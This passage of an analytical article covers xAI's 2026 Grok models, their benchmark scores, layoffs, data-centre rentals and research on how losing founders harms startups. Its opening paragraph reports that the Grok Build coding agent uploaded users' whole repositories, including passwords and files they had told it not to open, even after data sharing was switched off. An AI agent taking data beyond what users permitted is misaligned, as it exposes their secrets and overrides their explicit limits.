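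xAI's record under its new managers is mixed. On 14 July an AI researcher, Tinh Dang, reported that Grok Build, the company's coding agent, was uploading users' entire code repositories to xAI's cloud storage. The uploads included passwords for other services and files that users had told the agent not to open, and they continued even when a user had switched off the setting that shared data to improve the model. Dang calculated that the tool had sent 27,800 times more data than its task required. xAI turned off the uploads the same day, Musk promised to delete the data, and two days later the company published Grok Build's source code. The response was fast, but an outsider had found the problem.

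In September xAI said it had built entirely new safeguards for its next model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that the model let through only 3.3% of risky requests on a test of cybersecurity misuse, while rarely blocking legitimate security work. xAI designed that test itself, so the figure is weaker evidence than an independent result would be. Grok 4.7 also scored 62.4% on a biosafety benchmark from another company, LatchBio, and xAI said this was the highest score. The announcement doesn't name anyone responsible for the safeguards.

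### More people leave

After the founders left, xAI laid off about ten employees in May when it restructured the Grok team. At Cursor, 45 people left between April and late August, according to The Information. Cursor was hiring quickly and its headcount grew over the same period, so those exits look more like the usual turnover around an acquisition than a collapse.

The November layoffs were much larger. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported that about 60 people, most of the team that worked on the image and video generator Grok Imagine, had lost their jobs within a week. xAI had more than 1,200 employees in 2025, so 60 people would have been up to 5% of the company at that size.

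A layoff on this scale is a decision about products and is weak evidence of whether people want to work at xAI. Little remains of the four teams Musk set up in February. xAI now shares Macrohard with Tesla, Imagine has lost most of its staff, and coding depends heavily on Cursor. The Grok chatbot team, the only one not led by a co-founder, has changed least.

### Grok's scores from April to December

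Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, combines the results of several tests into one score called the Intelligence Index. It has changed the tests more than once in 2026, so scores from different months often aren't comparable.

| Model | Release | Score at the time | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | April | 53 | Just above Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | 54 | Fourth |
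| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 61 | Level with GPT-5.6 Sol, behind two Anthropic models |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 50 or less, in October | Seventh at best, in October |

The tests became much harder between the first two rows, so the small difference in scores understates the progress. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 53 on 30 April, but the same model got 38 on the version of the index in use by July.

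Grok 4.3 is the closest thing to a last product of the old team. Its score came out 36 days after the first reports that Kroiss was leaving, too soon for new managers to have planned and trained a large model. It scored four points higher than the latest version of its predecessor, Grok 4.20, and xAI charged about 40% less for input and 60% less for output. The old team, which Musk said had built the company wrongly, was still improving its models, though they were not among the best.

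Grok 4.5 was a much bigger step. It was the first model xAI had trained with Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reported that an internal memo compared the model to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The companies had delayed the launch by a few days to make the model more efficient.

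The memo's choice of rivals was realistic. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Grok 4.5 fourth, behind those two models and Anthropic's Fable 5, and ahead of all of Google's models. It scored 16 points higher than Grok 4.3. On a separate index of coding agents, Grok 4.5 running in Grok Build scored 76, four months after Musk had said that xAI's coding tools did not work. That score was about the same as GPT-5.5's in OpenAI's Codex and just below Fable 5's in Anthropic's Claude Code. Grok 4.5 cost about $2.50 per task, compared with $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5.

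Grok's low cost came partly from low prices, which a company can set at a loss. xAI's division lost $6.4 billion in 2025, so its prices are not good evidence of what its models cost to run. But Grok also had a real technical advantage, because it used only 1.9 million tokens per coding task, compared with 6.2 million for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 million for Fable 5.

The new model had a weakness too. On a test of factual knowledge, its accuracy rose from Grok 4.3's 35% to 52%, but its hallucination rate rose from 25% to 54%. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model gets wrong among all those it doesn't get right, and the rest are questions it declines to answer. Out of 100 questions, the figures work out roughly like this:

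| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 35 | 16 | 49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 52 | 26 | 22 |

Grok 4.5 had more knowledge but was also much more likely to guess. Artificial Analysis noted that this is common when a model gets larger.

Grok 4.6 followed five weeks later and came closer to the top score than any other Grok model in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave it 61 points, two fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 5. Its best results were on agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a long task by itself. On one set of office tasks, it needed about 53 steps on average, compared with about 103 for Opus 5.

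Axios wrote in *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had forced their way back into AI's "elite ranks". About three days after Grok 4.6 came out, Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had fallen behind. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Musk was talking about Grok's place in the market. A model can match its rivals on tests within weeks of a breakthrough, but customers take much longer to switch. Musk was also giving a pep talk, so he had little reason to tell staff that xAI had caught up.

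### The September model and the October index

Musk predicted in August that Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and would "exceed all current models". It took almost six weeks, and xAI's own results don't support the rest of the prediction. xAI compared Grok 4.7 with Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol on seven tests. Grok 4.7 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on five and Fable 5.1 on three, but it beat both on only two, which covered electrical engineering and legal work. Companies choose which tests to publish, so a neutral selection would probably have been less favorable.

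Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index on 27 October. Anthropic and OpenAI models held the first five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth with 50. No Grok model was in the top six, so Grok 4.7 ranked seventh at best, with 50 points or fewer, unless Artificial Analysis left it out.

xAI's position has probably worsened since then. By early December it had released no newer Grok language model, while the other three companies had released at least four models that rank above Gemini 4 Argon. The top entries on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* are now versions of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If the older models still count, Grok 4.7 can rank no higher than eleventh, and xAI no higher than fourth among companies.

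Some of the fall may come from the choice of tests. The October index dropped GDPval, a set of professional tasks on which Grok had done especially well. By xAI's figures, Grok 4.7 had a GDPval rating of 1,695, compared with 1,542 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came second on the new index. These ratings work like chess ratings, so a gap of 153 points means Grok 4.7 should win about 70% of direct comparisons with Astra.

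But Grok also did poorly on a test that stayed in the index. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a model has to complete long tasks by typing commands into a computer. xAI reported a score of 38% for Grok 4.7. The best model Artificial Analysis tested, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 67%. xAI and Artificial Analysis may have run the test differently, which could explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

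### Too many changes at once

Between April and July, xAI changed almost everything about how it made Grok, so it is hard to credit the summer's gains to the new managers or to the removal of the old ones.

The model itself tripled in size. Musk said Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion parameters. By the 6*ND* rule, training it on the same amount of text would take three times as much computing if the same share of the parameters was active. A model of that size should have scored considerably higher even if nobody had left. A larger model would also produce the pattern of more knowledge and more guessing.

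xAI had new chips as well, and trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300s. After pretraining, it put the model through reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of tasks, most of them in software engineering. Code suits this kind of training, because a program can check automatically whether a repair passes its tests. Cursor's engineers knew which tasks programmers actually struggle with, and its product could supply examples of suggestions that users had accepted or thrown away. That probably explains why Grok improved so much at coding in particular.

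The scores can't show whether Kroiss and the other co-founders would have done better or worse with the same chips, larger model and help from Cursor. Kroiss may even deserve some of the credit for Grok 4.5, which came out 15 weeks after the reports of his exit. Its design, data or early training could date from his time at xAI.

Grok 4.7 is better evidence of what xAI can do without him. It uses a new, larger base model, the product of pretraining, and came out 180 days after those reports. A long pretraining run takes a month or two, so xAI most likely did the pretraining after he had left. The company evidently still had people who could build a large model and get it to work. The model's results were respectable, but it did not keep xAI near the top for long.

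Grok 5 might have been a clearer test, since it was supposed to use the new training system Musk described in May, but it had not come out by early December.

### Renting out Colossus

xAI has had more obvious commercial success with its buildings and chips. It rents computing power in its Colossus data centers to Anthropic and has made a similar agreement with Google. Reflection AI, a smaller developer, is also a customer. PitchBook's forecast of $16.3 billion from AI infrastructure in 2026 is about five times what xAI and X together earned from everything in 2025.

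Anthropic and Google are also the companies whose models have pulled ahead of Grok. The simpler explanation for renting to them is that xAI had more chips than it could use well, though it might instead have given up on competing. In the spring it was getting only about 11% of the chips' theoretical speed. Renting out idle chips earns money, and the competitors could probably find capacity elsewhere anyway. Renting will be harder to justify if xAI's own researchers start running short of chips.

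The rental income is almost no evidence of the quality of xAI's research, because a customer who rents a data center doesn't care how good Grok is. It depends on power, cooling and construction, which are closer to Nordeen's field than to Kroiss's. The NAACP and other civil rights groups sued xAI over its power supply in April, alleging that its second Memphis-area site, Colossus 2, was operating without the air permits that federal law requires. In July Reuters reported that xAI had installed 59 gas turbines for the site, whose potential emissions were far above the level that requires a permit. If a court restricts the turbines, xAI could lose some of the power it needs for its tenants and for Grok.

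## Whether losing founders harms a company

The Next Web ended its March report on Kroiss and Nordeen by arguing that "no amount of capital" can restore a research culture after its creators have left. It listed what xAI still had, including the chips in Colossus, an audience for Grok on X, and SpaceX's money and engineers, but doubted that these would be enough.

The opposite view is that money, chips and users are enough, because a company that has them can hire new people. The economists Becker and Hvide (2015), in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, illustrated the idea with a small restaurant. The founder chooses the street corner, the menu and the first staff, and after that someone else may run the place just as well. The equivalent choices at an AI company would be its training software, first data center and early hires.

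On both views, founders matter at the start. The views differ on how much of the founders' contribution stays with the company after they leave.

### Founders at other AI companies

The table includes Musk among xAI's founders because the other companies' totals also include their leaders. Mistral is a French developer. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with two others. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, leads Thinking Machines Lab.

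| Company | Founded | Years to December 2026 | Founders | Still there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2023 | 3.7 | 12 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 11 | 11 | At least 2 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Almost 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 16 | 3 | Probably 2 |
| Mistral | 2023 | 3.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | 1.8 | 6 | 2 |

Some of these counts are better supported than others. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Sam Altman was still OpenAI's chief executive in August and that his co-founder Greg Brockman was running its daily operations. The count for DeepMind is based on the assumption that Shane Legg still works there. The counts for Anthropic and Mistral are based mainly on the absence of any reported departures.

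xAI is the only company in the table to have lost every founder except its leader. That is more striking because it started with so many. Suppose each founder had an even chance of leaving within three years, whatever the others did. A company with two founders besides the leader would lose both a quarter of the time, but one with eleven would lose them all about once in 2,000 cases. The xAI founders clearly didn't leave independently, since eight went within 66 days, so something they had in common probably drove many of the exits.

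The pace of xAI's founder departures was less unusual. Thinking Machines Lab lost four of its six founders within a year and a half of its launch, while xAI had lost only Kosic by the same age. Lilian Weng became the fourth founder to leave Thinking Machines in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*, reported that she blamed stress and workload for her poor health, and that OpenAI soon confirmed it was rehiring her to work on AI that builds better AI.

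OpenAI had lost about six of its eleven founders, including Musk, by its third anniversary in December 2018. It later built ChatGPT and now has one of the two highest-ranked models, which is good evidence that a laboratory can survive losing most of its founders. But Sutskever and John Schulman, two of its most important researchers, stayed until 2024, so OpenAI had more than eight years to train people who could take over from them, compared with three years at xAI.

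It is unclear whether keeping founders leads to better models. Anthropic has kept all its founders and makes the other top-ranked model, but Mistral has kept its founders too and isn't among the leaders. Success might also help a company keep its founders, because people have less reason to leave when it is doing well.

### Who counts as a founder, and who remains

xAI's total is high partly because its launch website presented the whole opening team. DeepMind counts only three founders. By its standard, Nordeen, a program manager from Tesla, might have been an early employee of xAI, and his exit would have attracted much less attention. Anthropic's usual total is seven, but people often introduce Benjamin Mann, who also came from OpenAI at the beginning, as a co-founder.

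Founders who remain at a company can hold very different jobs. Demis Hassabis is still at DeepMind, but he stepped down as chief executive in August. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the shake-up followed delays to models and several prominent exits. Hassabis became chair and handed daily operations to Koray Kavukçuoğlu, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. Kavukçuoğlu had spent 13 years at DeepMind and set up its deep learning team. If a research culture can survive a change of leader, DeepMind's should have a better chance under him than xAI's had under a president from Starlink.

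Brockman's record at OpenAI is harder to classify. *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії* (Сизов, 2026) reported that he lost most of his management duties in 2019, took a short leave in 2024, and now has the infrastructure and product teams reporting to him. The article also cited Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which credited him with important work on GPT-4 but portrayed him as disruptive and as encouraging internal rivalry. A founder who stays isn't always good for the company, and counting the founders who remain doesn't show this.

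### What happens when a founder dies

Founders often leave when a company is already in trouble, so comparing companies that lost founders with companies that kept them can make the departures look more harmful than they were. Economists avoid this problem by studying founders' deaths, which usually have nothing to do with how the business is doing. They compare each firm where a founder died with a similar firm where none did. If sales fell 10% at the first group of firms and rose 20% at the second, the estimated effect would be a loss of 30 percentage points in sales growth.

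*Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022) applied this method to nearly 1,500 deaths in Norway. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the study drew its cases from tax records on 73,000 firms founded between 1999 and 2015, and counted anyone who owned at least 10% of a firm at the start as an entrepreneur. Small startups were more likely to close after a death. Larger ones mostly kept going but grew much less, and their sales were about 60% lower on average.

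A sudden change of boss could cause some of this damage even if the successor were just as able. Becker and Hvide therefore also looked at firms whose chief executive had died. They found that the harm was much greater when the chief executive was a founder than when the firm had hired one from outside. Losing a founder who had only put up money did less harm than losing one who worked at the firm.

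In their 2015 draft, which used a smaller sample of 205 majority owners, Becker and Hvide expected firms to recover after an initial decline, but saw no sign of recovery even four or five years after the owner's death. That draft found no clear effect in the largest fifth of firms, those with more than about eight employees. The published study had seven times as many deaths, so it is the better guide, and it did find large effects at bigger startups. Still, the difference between the versions is a reason to treat the 60% as a rough estimate.

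*Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger study that uses US census and tax records to test whether a startup's first employees matter as well as its founders. In a corporation, it counts as founders those who worked at the company from the first quarter and were among its three best-paid people in the first year. Everyone else who worked there that year counts as an early joiner.

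They found about 26,000 firms where one founder or early joiner had died at 60 or younger during the firm's first six years. They matched each with a firm of the same age, industry, state and legal form, and with a similar founding team. To include firms that closed, they measured growth as

$$g = \frac{Y_t - Y_0}{\tfrac{1}{2}(Y_t + Y_0)}$$

*Y*₀ is the firm's employment or revenue in the year of the death, and *Y*ₜ is the same quantity in a later year. A firm that closes gets −2, and one that shrinks by a quarter gets about −0.29. The main estimates are converted back to ordinary percentages and cover roughly five years after the death.

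| Effect of losing one person | Founder | Early joiner |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −25% | −6% |
| Revenue | −29% | −6% |
| Employment, surviving firms only | −6.9% | −3.5% |
| Likelihood of closing within a year | 26% higher | 2% higher |

Most of the damage from losing a founder came from firms that closed. Among firms that survived, a founder's death cut employment by only about twice as much as an early joiner's. Firms that lost a founder recovered slightly between the first and second years, but still hadn't caught up with their matched comparison firms after ten years. Losing someone who had joined in the second year also hurt firms, but the effect was no longer significant after five years.

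Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with "organization capital", meaning a company's own routines, norms and unwritten knowledge. They argue that members of the first team create it and carry much of it in their heads. The Next Web meant something similar by a research culture, and the ten-year losses are the best evidence for its argument. Grief among colleagues could also hurt a company, but it would probably fade sooner, and it wouldn't easily explain why losing people with higher previous earnings did more harm.

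The effects were about the same in high-tech industries as elsewhere, so the results give no reason to expect more harm at xAI just because its work is technical. But losing an early joiner did more damage in industries with more college graduates, and AI research employs many of them.

The two studies' figures for founders differ widely, probably in part because they define founders differently. The American definition includes some well-paid employees who owned none of the company, which would lower the average. The Norwegian figure of 60% also applies only to larger startups.

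### From small firms to xAI

These studies are good evidence that losing a founder can do lasting harm, but xAI differs from the firms in them in several ways, most importantly that Musk stayed. The University of Warwick's *Entrepreneurs really do matter as study shows 60% sales drop*, on a 2013 version of the Norwegian research, reported that the death of a 50% owner had roughly half the effect of a majority owner's death. Becker suggested that sales may have fallen so much more than employment because the founder was an exceptional salesperson or inspired the staff to work harder. At xAI, Musk was mainly responsible for both selling and inspiring staff.

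Becker also warned against applying the results to a mature company, such as Apple when Steve Jobs died. He thought a better comparison was Jobs's departure in the 1980s, when Apple was less than ten years old. Apple struggled and didn't really regain its momentum until he came back in the 1990s. xAI is about as young as the firms Becker had in mind, but the equivalent of Jobs leaving Apple would be Musk leaving xAI.

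By the American definition, at most three of xAI's twelve founders would count as founders, and the rest would be early joiners. If the effects of their departures simply compounded, losing three founders at 25% each and eight early joiners at 6% each would leave a company about three-quarters smaller than it would otherwise have been. But Choi and colleagues included only firms with a single premature death, so they have no estimate for losing eleven people. The combined effect could be larger, because nobody from the original team would be left to teach the newcomers, or smaller, because several of the founders may have known much the same things.

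xAI's size suggests that losing founders would harm it less than the firms studied. In the 2013 sample, firms had two employees on average in their founding year, and three-quarters had four or fewer, according to VoxEU. A founder who leaves a company with more than 1,200 employees, as xAI had in 2025, takes a much smaller share of what its staff know. Choi and colleagues likewise found larger losses when five or fewer members of the first team were still at the firm. Closure, which accounts for much of the average effect, was also unlikely for a division of SpaceX.

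How the founders left matters too, but it is hard to say whether it helped or hurt xAI. A founder who resigns can hand over work and answer questions later, as Yang offered to do. If Musk dismissed someone for poor results, and judged those results correctly, xAI may even have gained. But unlike the founders in the studies, who had died, those who left xAI can help competitors. Kosic took what he had learned to OpenAI, and others can recruit former colleagues.

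Other studies give some support to the view that founders can be replaced. Becker and Hvide cited research on 156 fast-growing companies that went public. Almost none of them changed their line of business between receiving venture funding and the IPO, but their management teams changed often. This evidence is limited because the sample includes only companies that succeeded, leaving out those that lost their managers and failed before reaching an IPO.

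A 1985 study examined 53 American public companies where a senior manager had died. Share prices fell on average after the deaths, but rose when the dead manager was both chief executive and founder. Investors apparently thought some founders had stayed too long. Those companies were probably much older than xAI, though, and share prices reflect what investors expect, not how a company later performs.

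Sales and employment, the main measures in the two large studies, would also be misleading at xAI. Much of its income comes from renting out Colossus, and Musk can replace staff by buying a company, as he did with Cursor. A typical startup in Norway couldn't do that. The firms in these studies failed to recover with ordinary resources, so the studies can't support The Next Web's claim about "no amount of capital".

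The American results also suggest that the founders may be too small a group to judge the loss by. xAI's first-year staff included people who weren't listed on the launch website, and the idea of organization capital implies that they also hold part of the company's research culture. If many of them are still there, xAI has kept more of that culture than the number of remaining founders suggests. No published figure shows how many have stayed.
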